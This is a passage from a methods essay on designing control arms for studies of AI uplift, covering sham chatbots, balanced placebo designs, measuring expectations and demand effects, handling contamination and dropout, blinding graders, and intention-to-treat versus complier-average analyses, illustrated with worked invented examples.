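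The caring description convinced 88% of those who read it, while the manipulative description convinced only 44%. People who thought the AI cared rated it as more effective, and their conversations grew warmer over time. A language model responds to its user's tone, so people who were friendlier to it received friendlier replies. Two groups that use the same chatbot but hold different beliefs about it therefore don't receive the same treatment.

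### Experiments with users who know chatbots

Recent experiments mostly find that descriptions of AI change what people expect and how they rate a system, but not what they achieve. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The researchers presented it as a plain mouse, as one with predictive AI, and as one guided by signals from the body. They staged a small setup error and asked people to take off their wristwatches to avoid interfering with a sensor that measured nothing. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but speed and accuracy barely changed, and perceived workload and usability did not differ significantly. The ethics committee approved the study in December 2024, so these students, nearly all from technical fields,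 would have known ChatGPT and its rivals.

No participant in that study suspected deception, even when an interviewer asked, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the null result. Clicking on targets may leave little room for belief to improve performance. Von Felten and colleagues add that a 2025 study of fake control settings for social media feeds also found no placebo effects.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 2,610 people talked to the same flattering version of GPT-4o under different labels. One label warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The paper reports that warning labels changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

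The most useful experiment for designing a sham chatbot varied the model described to participants separately from the model they used. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models. A landing page might describe GPT-3.5 as GPT-5, or the reverse. Participants then worked with the model to create an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms.

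Participants did better work with a stronger model, but the description of the model had no statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of the description was about a third as large as the effect of moving up one model tier (0.14 against 0.44), with an implied 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.39. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, so noise could have hidden a small effect of belief.

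How the model was described did affect how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages than people with an undersold one, and their submissions stayed about twice as close to the model's wording. After people had used the models for three tasks, the gap in their ratings had narrowed but not closed.

These sessions were short, so they could not show whether belief in AI keeps people going through a trial that lasts for weeks.

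### What a sham chatbot could be

The table lists four options for a sham chatbot. The entries on whether users would notice the sham are estimates, because this depends on the task and on how well users know current models.

| Sham | What stays the same | How soon users would notice | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted replies | The chat window and taking turns | Within a few messages on a technical task | Its questions prompt users to think aloud | Wastes time and frustrates people |
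| Generic advice in fluent prose | Also the length and tone of replies | At the first specific question | Novices benefit from "write a plan and check each step" | Vague reassurance stops people from searching elsewhere |
| A much weaker model | Also a real conversation about the user's problem | Perhaps not in a short session, sooner if users know better models | Answers the easier questions correctly | Makes confident errors |
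| The same model without the relevant knowledge | Also the style, speed and reasoning | At once if it refuses, later if it only omits details | Helps with planning, arithmetic and morale | May invent what it doesn't know |

Scripted replies are the easiest to keep free of useful knowledge, but they don't keep people's expectations up well. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that their descriptions of the AI had more effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. A control group using ELIZA would therefore differ from the AI group in its expectations as well as in the help it received. Scripts work much better for tasks where replies can be vague, such as a chat about someone's feelings, than for laboratory work.

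A weaker model resembles an active placebo in a drug trial, except that it contains some of the active ingredient, like the very low doses in some psychedelic trials. If people already have the weaker model, comparing it with the stronger one measures marginal uplift. METR's comparison of two models can be read this way.

Morabito and colleagues had an advantage because their participants used a custom interface that did not reveal the model. Researchers using a weaker model should also make both models reply at the same speed, delaying the faster one if necessary, and give both the same instructions about length and format.

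Withholding knowledge from the same model produces the sham most similar to the real AI, but is the hardest approach to do well. Researchers could instruct the model not to discuss the topic, filter its answers, or train a copy without the relevant texts. Users may coax an instructed model into answering, and will be able to tell from refusals which group they are in. A model trained without the texts may give plausible but false answers. It would be better for the sham to say it is unsure of a detail and keep helping with the rest of the task. Even then, its general help might provide much of what a novice needs.

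### Is the sham chatbot inert?

A sham chatbot can make people perform worse, which makes the real AI look better than it is. The acupuncture dispute was about the opposite problem, shams that might help too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices score 70 with the AI and 58 with a sham that neither helps nor misleads them, so the AI's advantage is 12 points. If the sham instead recommends a wrong reagent and lowers their scores by 8 points, they will score 50, and the AI's advantage will appear to be 20 points.

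This sham has a negative f in the formula used earlier for acupuncture, (1 − f)S + b. With a specific effect S of 12 and no bias b, a loss of 8 points makes f equal to −2/3, and the formula gives 20. A developer who wanted a model to look useful, or a safety researcher who wanted it to look dangerous, could inflate the measured effect this way by using a bad enough sham.

Researchers can check for both problems before the trial. They can have the sham attempt the task by itself, then ask experts who don't know which system wrote the replies to count the correct and incorrect steps. They can also ask a few volunteers from outside the trial to use the sham and say when they became suspicious.

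Researchers can also check the sham against a third group with no chatbot. If people with the sham do worse than this group, the sham has probably misled them or wasted their time. If they do better, the reason could be their belief that they had AI help, useful advice from the sham, or disappointment among the people who got no chatbot. The transcripts may help researchers tell which explanation is right.

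### The balanced placebo design

A sham control group shows what AI adds when everyone believes they have it. To measure the effect of that belief, and whether it changes the effect of the AI, researchers can independently vary what people get and what they are told. This is called a balanced placebo design, and psychologists studying alcohol made it well known in the 1970s. They gave some people vodka with tonic water and others plain tonic, and told half of each group that the drink contained alcohol and the other half that it didn't. They could then separate the effects of alcohol from the effects of believing one had drunk it.

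Here is an invented version for AI, with mean scores out of 100.

| | Given AI | Not given AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told they have AI | 70 | 58 |
| Not told they have AI | 64 | 55 |

The group that scored 58 used a sham AI. The group that scored 55 should get the same sham material, presented as ordinary software, so that the groups differ only in how the material is described to them.

The AI effect is the difference across a row:

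- 70 − 58 = 12 points among people told they have AI
- 64 − 55 = 9 points among people not told

The belief effect is the difference down a column:

- 70 − 64 = 6 points among people given AI
- 58 − 55 = 3 points among people not given it

The interaction measures how much the effect of AI depends on belief:

(70 − 58) − (64 − 55) = 12 − 9 = 3

The difference between the two belief effects is also 3, because it uses the same four numbers. This difference could arise if believers ask the AI more questions.

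An ordinary unblinded trial would compare 70 with 55 and report 15 points. Of these, 9 come from AI without belief, 3 from belief without AI, and 3 from the combination. A sham-controlled trial would report 12, because the 3 points from the combination also depend on the AI. The 12-point effect applies to people who know they are using a chatbot, and the 9-point effect to people whose search engine or spreadsheet uses AI without their knowledge, so calling either one "the" effect of AI would be misleading.

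Measuring an interaction requires a large sample. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, about 25 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point effect. Detecting the 3-point interaction would take about 785 people in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in total, because the estimate combines the random error of four means. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues, the closest to a balanced placebo design among those described here, had nine people for each combination of real and described model, which is too few to show whether belief matters more with a better model.

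The calculation also assumes that people in the sham group keep believing they have AI. If they see through the sham after ten minutes, become annoyed and score 53 instead of 58, the AI effect among people told they have AI will appear to be 17 points and the interaction 8.

### Giving AI help without announcing it

The hardest group to create is the one that gets AI without knowing it. People who drink enough vodka can tell they've had alcohol, whatever the experimenter says, and chatbot users can tell they're using AI even sooner. Leaving out the AI label doesn't hide it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the participants who saw no AI label still said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% remembered seeing a label that wasn't there.

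Researchers could have a person type or read out the AI's answers. But participants would then believe they had a human expert, and that belief could help them as much as believing they had an AI. Some opinion studies that present an AI as human have the same problem.

A more promising approach is to put the AI inside something people don't think of as AI. For example, a laboratory manual could show hints beside each step, written by a model in response to the participant's last result. Researchers could present the same model-written hints to one group as AI-written and to another as part of the manual, and give generic hints to the groups without AI. Participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, however, so the experiment would measure the effect of a hint panel rather than a chatbot.

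For most questions about chatbots, it would be better to tell all participants that they are using AI and vary only which model they think it is. A two-by-two version could cross a strong and a weak model with accurate and swapped descriptions. This separates the effects of a new model's abilities from those of its reputation, which is often what people want to know about a release, and it requires much less deception. It doesn't show how believing you are using AI compares with believing you are not.

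### Deception and debriefing

All of these designs withhold something from participants. Morabito and colleagues used the consent form to tell participants that they would be using a language model and that the researchers would analyse their conversations, and misled them only about the model's quality. Giving people AI in secret goes further, because they can't object to an AI company processing what they write.

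Researchers usually remedy the deception by explaining it at the end and letting participants withdraw their data. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) hid advertisements in a chatbot's answers, then let participants opt out with full pay. In the experiment by Villa and colleagues, one of the 30 participants refused permission to use their data after the debriefing. The experimenter did not know who had refused, so nobody had to refuse in person.

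Withdrawals can also bias the results. If people who struggled with a sham are more likely to withdraw their data, the remaining sham group will look better than the full group was, and the AI's measured advantage will shrink. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group. Before debriefing participants, they should also ask what they believed, since afterwards people may claim to have seen through the trick.

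Researchers have more to address in a debriefing when the sham gave advice. Telling participants that a computer mouse contained no AI corrects their false belief, but someone who followed a sham's wrong instructions for handling a chemical may already be hurt, and someone who confided in a sham counsellor may have put off getting help. Researchers should therefore screen a sham's answers for safety as carefully as the real system's, and correct any false information it gave each participant.

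Medical trials avoid most of the deception by telling patients in advance that they may receive a placebo. AI researchers could likewise tell participants that some of them will get a limited assistant, and that nobody will learn which one they had until the end. This is the most defensible arrangement, and it allows a fair comparison of the two assistants. But it can't reproduce the "told they have AI" row of the table, because people who know their assistant may be the limited one will probably expect less of it, and may give up on it sooner when it makes a mistake.

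## Measuring expectations and demand effects

Most AI studies will have no sham control. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, so researchers need to find out what each group expected and how much that could have changed the result. Psychologists who test "brain training" video games have worked on this problem for years, because their participants also know which treatment they are getting.

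Researchers usually give the comparison group an active control, meaning another activity that takes about as long. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argue that an active control rules out a placebo effect only if both groups expect the same improvement on each outcome. Suppose people with a chatbot expect to write a laboratory plan faster, while people with a search engine expect to write a more accurate one. Even if both groups are equally hopeful overall, their expectations could favour the chatbot on speed and the search engine on accuracy.

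### Asking people outside the study

To check whether expectations matched across games, Boot and colleagues showed people who were not in a training study either a fast action game or a game such as Tetris or The Sims, then asked whether playing it would improve vision, attention, spatial ability and memory. The predicted improvements matched those in published training studies, according to *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* (Stothart, Simons and colleagues, 2014). The published improvements could therefore be placebo effects, but they could also be real, since anyone who watches a frantic shooting game might correctly guess that it trains quick visual attention.

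The test is more informative when predictions and results differ. In trials, walking programmes improve cognition more than stretching and toning programmes do. Stothart and colleagues described one of these programmes to each respondent, showed videos of three cognitive tasks, and asked how much the programme would help with each task. Respondents expected stretching and toning to help about as much as walking, if anything slightly more. Different expectations are therefore unlikely to explain the walkers' greater improvement.

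The exclusions weaken this conclusion. The researchers kept only 171 of 657 recruits, and those they dropped included people who knew of a link between aerobic exercise and cognition. Volunteers for a real exercise trial may well know of that link. Each respondent also read about only one programme, whereas participants in a trial may know what the other group is getting, and participants in an AI study almost certainly will. Researchers planning an AI study should describe both conditions to the outside volunteers, tell each volunteer which one to imagine receiving, and ask for a prediction on every outcome.

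Few brain-training researchers have measured participants' expectations. Masurovsky (2020), in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, reviewed studies of healthy older adults and found four that measured them. In one, participants expected more from the control group's puzzle games than from the training games. The training group still improved more on a memory test, so expectations can't easily explain the result.

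### The flyer experiment

The best-known evidence that expectations can raise test scores comes from a 2016 experiment in which Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues used two different flyers to recruit students. One flyer stated that "numerous studies have shown working memory training can increase fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The other just offered course credits for taking part in a study. Denkinger, Spano and colleagues (2021) quote both flyers in *Assessing the Impact of Expectations in Cognitive Training and Beyond*.

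According to Jarrett (2016), in *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*, the 50 participants then took intelligence tests, spent an hour on a standard memory-training task, and took more tests the next day. An hour of training is too short to plausibly raise intelligence, and both groups did equally well at the training task. Yet only those who had answered the promising flyer improved on the intelligence tests. Waltrip (2020), in *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement*, gives the effects as 0.39 and 0.51 standard deviations on two reasoning tests. Bownds (2016), in *placebo effects in brain training*, quotes the researchers' conversion to a gain of 5 to 10 IQ points.

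Participants chose which flyer to answer, so the wording of the flyer may not have caused the difference in scores. Those who answered the flyer promising improvement believed more strongly that intelligence can change. The flyer may have persuaded them of this, or it may have attracted people who already believed it and were keener to do well.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect:

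- Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, report that a replication with the same recruitment method and sample size found no improvement in either group. They then recruited 50 students with a promising poster and again found no significant gain in reasoning, whether or not the students believed that intelligence can change.
- Denkinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Katz and colleagues in which one flyer promised gains in intelligence and no pay, and the other promised only money. After 20 sessions, both groups had improved more than an active control group, but they did not differ from each other.
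- Waltrip used flyers much like the originals and analysed 168 students who took part online. Those who answered the promising flyer did worse, by 0.38 standard deviations.

None of these is conclusive. A replication with 25 people per group can easily miss an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Waltrip's students all watched a video about placebo effects before they started. Both groups also scored lower on the second test than on the first, so boredom may have masked any effect of the flyers.

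Randomising expectations removes self-selection. In *Expectation effects in working memory training*, Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) assigned about 125 people to memory training or a trivia game, and independently to positive or negative expectations. They told participants what to expect and manipulated test items so that people felt they were getting better or worse. People given positive expectations did better across ten cognitive tests (p = 0.044), but this was a one-sided test, and a conventional two-sided test would give about 0.09. After the researchers explained the deception, the effect of expectation was no longer significant, but the effect of training still was.

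Denkinger and colleagues found three other training experiments that manipulated expectations, two of which detected no effect on cognition. In one of these two, people who had heard that the training worked tended to engage with it more. Goncalves et al. (2026) still list both trials that found an effect of expectations and trials that did not. Expectations probably have at most a modest effect on cognitive tests, but these tests, unlike a chatbot, give people little chance to act on their beliefs.

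### What to ask, and when

Bang's index scores guesses about which group participants are in, so it is useless when everyone knows their group. Researchers can instead ask participants about their expectations, their effort and what they think the study is for. The questions below are for an invented trial in which novices attempt 20 laboratory steps.

| When | Sample question | What the answers show |
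|---|---|---|
| Before allocation | "How many of the 20 steps would you get right with a chatbot? With only a search engine?" | Beliefs that allocation cannot have changed |
| After learning the allocation | "How many do you now expect to get right?" "How do you feel about your group, from 1 (very disappointed) to 7 (very pleased)?" | Hope and disappointment caused by allocation |
| After first use | "Now that you have tried it, how many do you expect to get right?" | Earlier beliefs mixed with experience of the tool |
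| After each task, before any feedback | "How hard did you try, from 0 to 10?" "How much did you want to do well?" | Effort and motivation |
| At the end, before debriefing | "What do you think this study was trying to find out?" Then: "Which result do you think the researchers wanted?" | Whether people could have tried to please the researchers |

Asking participants to predict their score as a number lets researchers compare the forecast with the result. Kloft and colleagues asked people how many of 200 responses they would get right with and without the supposed AI, and afterwards asked how many they had got right in each case. Researchers should first ask about the study's purpose in an open-ended question, because a list of possible answers would suggest purposes that participants may not have considered.

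A question about expectations measures different things depending on when participants answer it. If the chatbot group expects more than the search group before anyone has started, allocation caused the difference. If the gap appears only after first use, the chatbot may have given good answers. By the end of the study, participants may remember having expected whatever happened. Denkinger and colleagues note that in pain research, experience seems to create stronger expectations than verbal instructions do. Ten minutes with a chatbot may therefore change participants' expectations more than the consent form's description of it.

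Self-reported effort has a similar weakness. In Waltrip's experiment, students who had answered the promising flyer reported less effort on the final test, 4.0 out of 10 against 5.6, and a statistical analysis suggested this explained their worse results. But they rated their effort after the test, and as Waltrip points out, people who did badly may have claimed not to have tried. Researchers should also record signs of effort besides self-reports, such as time spent and the number of attempts after a failure.

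Asking people what they expect can change their expectations. Someone who hadn't considered whether a chatbot would help may start to when asked. Liu and colleagues also worry that repeated questions will reveal a study's purpose. Researchers can check for these effects by giving the early questions to a random half of each group. If both halves perform similarly, the questions probably did little harm.

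### Hinting at the result

Participants who try to please the researchers may not admit it, so questionnaires can't measure demand effects well. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) propose creating demand on purpose. The researchers tell one random subgroup that they hope for high answers and another that they hope for low ones. If participants shift their answers in the direction the researchers hope for, the average answer without any demand lies between the averages of the two subgroups.

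This reasoning depends on two assumptions. First, people must not deliberately go against the hints. De Quidt and colleagues' online appendix classifies participants by how their choices changed under different hints. In a game about sharing money, 180 of 266 people moved with the hints and 7 against them. In a choice about risk, 146 of 247 moved with them and 16 against. People might resist more often when the subject is politics and they dislike the result the researchers want. Second, the hints must be at least as strong as any clues the study already contains. A single sentence of instructions may be a weaker clue to participants than half an hour with a chatbot obviously designed to change their minds.

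In de Quidt and colleagues' seven experiments, with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) also found small effects in survey experiments. The World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects* describes their strategy of inducing demand as similar to de Quidt and colleagues'. But de Quidt and colleagues' appendix also reports much larger effects in a design that compared the same people's choices with and without a hint. The hint to choose more raised choices by 0.51 standard deviations in the sharing game and 0.38 in the risk task. People in this design had already made a choice, so they knew how to change it to suit the researchers.

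Researchers should therefore use the estimate from the design closest to theirs. Mummolo and Peterson's result is the best guide for an online survey in which people read a message and state an opinion once. The average of 0.13 suits short online tasks in which people make choices. A persuasion study that asks the same opinion question before and after a conversation is closer to the design with the larger effects. None of these estimates transfers well to studies in which participants spend weeks in a laboratory and come to know the staff, so researchers running such studies should test their own hints.

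Here is an invented persuasion study with mean agreement on a 100-point scale.

| | Told researchers hope for high agreement | No hint | Told researchers hope for low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with persuasive AI | 63 | 62 | 59 |
| Neutral chat | 53 | 51 | 50 |

Without hints, the effect is 62 − 51 = 11 points. To find the smallest effect that demand could leave, compare the lowest AI mean with the highest control mean:

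59 − 53 = 6 points

The largest is the reverse:

63 − 50 = 13 points

The effect without demand lies between 6 and 13 points. This range allows for the worst case, in which demand pushes the two groups in opposite directions. If both groups feel the same demand, most of it cancels out. The effect is 10 points when everyone hears that the researchers hope for high agreement, and 9 when everyone hears that they hope for low agreement.

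Sampling error widens the range. With 500 people in each cell and a standard deviation of 25 points, the lower bound of 6 has a margin of error of about 3 points either side. The full study would need 3,000 people, though researchers could first test the hints in a separate, cheaper sample.

Hints work differently when the outcome is performance, because people can easily try less hard but can't choose to know more biology. In an uplift study, the search group might infer that it is supposed to do badly and stop making an effort. Telling a random subset of that group that the researchers hope it will do well would show how much effort the group had been holding back. These bounds also don't capture expectancy effects, which don't depend on wanting to please anyone.

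### Why adjusting for expectation can mislead

Researchers who measure expectations may want to adjust for them statistically by comparing people in the two groups who had the same expectations. This is safe if they measured expectations before allocation, and it can make the estimate more precise. Adjusting for later measurements can badly bias the estimate, because the treatment may have changed the expectations.

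Suppose a chatbot gives excellent advice and raises scores by 10 points. Its users notice that the advice is good and become more confident. Their confidence has no effect on their scores, but it is higher wherever the advice helped. Adjusting for confidence would remove part of the 10 points from the estimated effect and attribute that part to expectation, even though all of it came from the advice.

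Adjustment can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the chatbot doesn't change scores at all. Half the people in each group have laboratory experience and score 70, and the rest score 50, so both groups average 60. After an hour, only the experienced people in the search group feel confident, but everyone in the chatbot group does because the chatbot is encouraging. Researchers who compare only the confident people in each group will find an average of 60 with the chatbot and 70 without it. They will wrongly conclude that the chatbot lowers scores by 10 points, when the difference arises because all the confident people in the search group are experienced and only half of those in the chatbot group are.

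Randomising how the AI is described avoids both mistakes. When researchers randomly assign participants to read a glowing or a modest description, any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the description. The balanced placebo design also varies the AI itself.

Randomising the description also allows a rough estimate of how much expectation affects scores. Suppose the glowing description raises expectations by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and scores by 2 points out of 100. Each point of expectation then raises scores by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 points. If the chatbot group's expectations were 1.5 points higher than the search group's, expectation might explain about 2.5 points of the difference between their scores. This assumes that the description affects scores only through expectation, and that expectation affects scores equally in both groups. The second assumption is doubtful,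 because only the chatbot group can act on high expectations by asking the chatbot more.

Researchers must check that the description they gave participants changed what participants expected. Kloft and colleagues' negative description of an AI failed to lower expectations. Parong and colleagues' negative message lowered them, but only to neutral (4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.24 for the positive message). If the descriptions barely change expectations, finding no difference in scores is almost no evidence about whether expectations affect scores.

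### Cheaper defences

Researchers can easily keep recruitment text neutral. An advertisement can invite people to "a study of how beginners solve laboratory problems" instead of asking whether AI can turn them into biologists. The consent form still has to say that some people will use AI, but it needn't say what the researchers hope to find. In *Cognitive Flexibility Training*, a trial with older adults, the information booklet said that the researchers hoped for positive effects. Most participants later assumed they were in the experimental group, and the researchers suspected that the booklet had led people to put extra effort into the final tests. The evidence from the flyer experiments is weak, but there is little reason to risk raising participants' expectations.

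Observed outcomes protect a study against mistaking people's feeling of being more capable for real improvement. Denkinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took a dummy pill they believed was Ritalin, a stimulant. They reported feeling more alert but did no better on cognitive tests. A researcher who wants to know whether AI speeds up work should time the work. Persuasion researchers can add a choice that costs participants something, such as whether to donate part of their payment to a campaign.

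It also helps to include a task on which extra effort could improve scores but the AI could not, such as a dull attention test that everyone takes without AI. If the chatbot group does better on that too, its members were probably trying harder in general. For brain training studies, Denkinger and colleagues suggest both such a task and a later test in a different laboratory with new staff, where any excitement about the original study should have faded.

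Paying participants for accurate answers or completed steps gives both groups a reason to try, and means that anyone who does badly just to confirm a hypothesis earns less. The pay rates must be the same in both groups. Opinions have no correct answer, so in a persuasion study this works for factual questions but not for opinion ratings.

Finally, the control group should get something worth having, preferably something that is offered to both groups and can't affect the outcome, such as a certificate or a laboratory course after the last test. A well-made search tutorial might also prevent disappointment, but it would improve people's searching and so change the comparator. Promising AI access later would turn the control group into a waiting list.

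## Running, analysing and reporting the control arm

After random assignment, people in the control group can gain access to AI, pick up tips from the AI group, become discouraged or drop out. The AI can also change during the study. The table shows how to prevent, detect and report each problem. Many of these practices come from the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed.

| Problem | Prevention | Detection | What to report |
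|---|---|---|---|
| Secret AI use | Managed devices, blocked sites, supervised sessions | Device logs, and an amnesty at the end | How many control participants used AI, how often, and how the researchers know |
| AI answers in search results | One policy for the whole study, set on the study's own devices | Saved copies of the result pages participants saw | The search engine, its settings, and the share of searches that returned an AI answer |
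| Shared tips | Separate sessions or sites, with friends assigned together | Questions about whom participants know and what they discussed | How many people had contact with the other group |
| Dropout and low effort | Equal pay and equal attention from staff | Attendance and active working time, checked weekly by group | Losses, reasons and effort in each group |
| Model updates | A fixed model version for the whole study | The same test questions sent to the model every day | The exact version, the dates of use and any change |

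### Secret AI use

Researchers can lend participants managed laptops and block AI sites on both the laptops and the network, as in the trial behind *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Neither measure stops people from asking a chatbot at home, and in a trial that lasts for weeks, participants go home knowing what they need help with. Short tasks are easier to protect, because researchers can hand them out at the start of a session and collect everything at the end.

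An amnesty after the last test lets participants admit they broke the rules and still receive full pay. Some will still be too embarrassed to confess, so the number who do is a minimum for how many broke the rules. In the novice biology trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI.

It is better to keep control participants who break the rules in the main analysis and report a second analysis without them. Some of the experts suggested removing rule-breakers or excluding their data, but these participants may be unusually stuck or determined, and the AI group contains similar people whom nobody has removed. The biology researchers ran the second analysis, and leaving out the four rule-breakers did not change any conclusion.

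Participants can also find the answers themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a few participants discovered that questions from two public benchmarks were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look up answers to the other. Searching for the questions before the study would have been an easy precaution.

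AI answers in search results need checking throughout a study, because a search company can turn on a new feature at any time.

### Shared tips and shared equipment

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination from spillover, in which the AI's help reaches the control group through other people. For example, someone in the AI group might tell a friend in the control group which reagent the chatbot recommended.

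Staggered sessions keep the groups apart, but they can introduce a new difference between them. If the AI group always comes in the morning and the control group in the evening, tiredness could explain part of the result. Researchers can avoid this by swapping the times halfway through.

*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes other ways to limit spillover, used in a trial of AI-written messages that encouraged students to save resources. The researchers put friends who enrolled together in the same group, recruited at most one person per dormitory room, and didn't tell participants that there were different groups until the end.

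Assigning friends or teams together has a statistical cost, because people in a team tend to resemble each other. If n people are in teams of m, and the correlation between teammates' scores is ρ, the study is only as precise as one with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

people assigned individually. With 200 people in teams of five and a correlation of 0.1, that is 200 / 1.4, or about 143 people. The cost is usually worth paying when teammates would otherwise share AI output every day.

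*STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a further problem in laboratory studies, where a participant who contaminates a shared hood can ruin the next user's samples. Researchers should therefore record who used which equipment and when.

### Dropout and low effort

If the control participants who find the tasks hardest drop out, and researchers analyse only the people who remain, the apparent effect of AI shrinks. Suppose the AI group averages 58, and the control group has 50 weak participants who score 40 and 50 strong ones who score 60. The control average is 50 and the AI group's advantage is 8 points. If 25 of the weak participants leave, the control average rises to 53.3 and the advantage falls to 4.7. Kelly and colleagues use this kind of dropout as an example and say it would leave a more skilled control group, but they conclude that it would inflate the apparent effect.

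The bias can go the other way if researchers count dropouts as failures. Counting them is reasonable if people left because they found the task too hard, since a novice who gives up has not succeeded. But if they left because they were annoyed at not getting AI, it exaggerates the effect of AI. Researchers therefore need to ask people why they are leaving.

Equal dropout rates are only weak evidence that dropout hasn't biased a comparison, especially in small studies. *Beyond Access* (2026), a trial of AI help in a statistics course, assigned 50 students to three groups and analysed 37, after excluding those who missed two or more topics. The groups lost 4 of 17, 5 of 17 and 4 of 16, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference. But if two groups of 17 had lost 4 and 10 students, the usual exact test would still have given a p-value of about 0.08. Equal numbers also don't show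 that the same kinds of students left each group.

Low effort is harder to detect than dropout. Kelly and colleagues recommend logging active and idle time, revisions and keyboard activity, and including attention checks. In the novice biology trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, even though the internet-only group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them. However, a questionnaire could miss a modest difference.

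### Model updates

A developer can update a model without telling its users. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. If the developer won't, sending the model the same questions every day will at least reveal large changes.

Researchers sometimes change the treatment on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection for the study of novices and biology benchmarks, and the researchers made it available to keep conditions realistic. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. This was almost inevitable, because even if the new model had raised its users' scores by 10 points, the average across all participants would have risen by only 1.1.

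### Blinding graders and analysts

A workable procedure for blinding graders has four steps:

1. Replace names with random codes, and remove file names, dates and other metadata.
2. Mix the two groups' work in random order and give it to graders who have no other role in the study.
3. Train the graders on sample answers, then have at least two of them score the same work to see how well they agree. Kelly and colleagues suggest requiring an intraclass correlation above 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.
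4. Give graders some answers a second time, weeks later, to check whether their standards have drifted.

These steps may not hide AI's writing style. A chatbot-drafted plan may have tidy headings, long bulleted lists and a confident summary, and a grader who notices may score it more generously or more harshly. Suppose graders give 3 extra points to any plan that looks AI-written, and 70% of the AI group's plans look that way, compared with 10% of the control group's. The AI group then gains an average of 3 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 1.8 points over the control group from style alone.

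The best way to keep writing style from affecting grades is to collect answers in a form that leaves little room for it. Participants can enter each reagent, volume and temperature in its own box, and graders can check the entries against a list of correct values. If the task needs continuous prose, an editor can put every answer into the same format. Rewriting the answers is riskier, because an editor or a language model may accidentally correct a mistake. Measuring a physical outcome, such as whether cells are alive, avoids the problem because there is no written answer to grade.

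Researchers can also ask graders to guess which group each answer came from and, as with patients' guesses, to explain why. A reason such as "it has the usual chatbot headings" indicates that information about the group leaked to the grader, while "it was very good" does not.

Analysts are hard to blind if the data include chatbot logs, which show who had AI. A colleague can withhold the logs until the main analysis is complete. Decisions about rule-breaking are also hard to blind, because a description such as "used ChatGPT at home" reveals that the participant was in the control group. Whoever decides whether this counts as a violation should at least not know the participant's score.

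### Analysing people as assigned

Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to AI with everyone assigned to the control group, whatever they actually used, while per-protocol analysis compares only the people who followed the rules. Kelly and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. It doesn't settle how to handle people who left without a score, so researchers still have to decide beforehand whether to count them as failures or estimate their scores, and show whether the choice changes the results.

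The two analyses can give different impressions of the same trial. In the novice biology trial, 68.8% of everyone assigned to LLMs completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The first result is safer to quote because having AI could have affected who kept attending. A large bias is unlikely, though, since the per-protocol analysis left out 13 people from one group and 12 from the other.

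An invented example shows how per-protocol analysis goes wrong. Suppose 85% of the AI group and 10% of the control group use AI, and there are three types of participants.

| Type of participant | Share of each group | Score in AI group | Score in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI only if assigned to it | 75% | 60.7 | 50 |
| Uses AI in either group | 10% | 70 | 70 |
| Never uses AI | 15% | 40 | 40 |
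| Everyone | 100% | 58.5 | 50.5 |

The intention-to-treat difference is 58.5 − 50.5 = 8 points. This is the effect of assigning people to AI, and it understates the effect of using AI because some people ignored their assignment. A per-protocol analysis compares AI users in the AI group, who average 61.8, with non-users in the control group, who average 48.3. The difference of 13.4 points (calculated before rounding) is too large, because the AI users include the keenest people and the non-users include the least able.

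Researchers can correct for imperfect compliance by dividing the difference in scores by the difference in AI use:

8 / (0.85 − 0.10) = 8 / 0.75 ≈ 10.7 points

This recovers the true effect in the first row of the table. Assignment changed AI use only for that 75% of participants, so the whole 8-point difference must come from them. This instrumental-variable estimate is called the complier average causal effect. It does not measure the effect on the other 25%, and it assumes that nobody would use AI only when assigned to the control group.

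The correction also assumes that assignment affects scores only by changing whether people use AI. Expectancy effects and disappointment violate this assumption. Suppose that being assigned to AI, rather than to the control group, raises everyone's score by 2 points through higher morale, even for people who never open the chatbot. Only 6 of the 8 points then come from AI use, and the true effect of using it is

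(8 − 2) / 0.75 = 8 points

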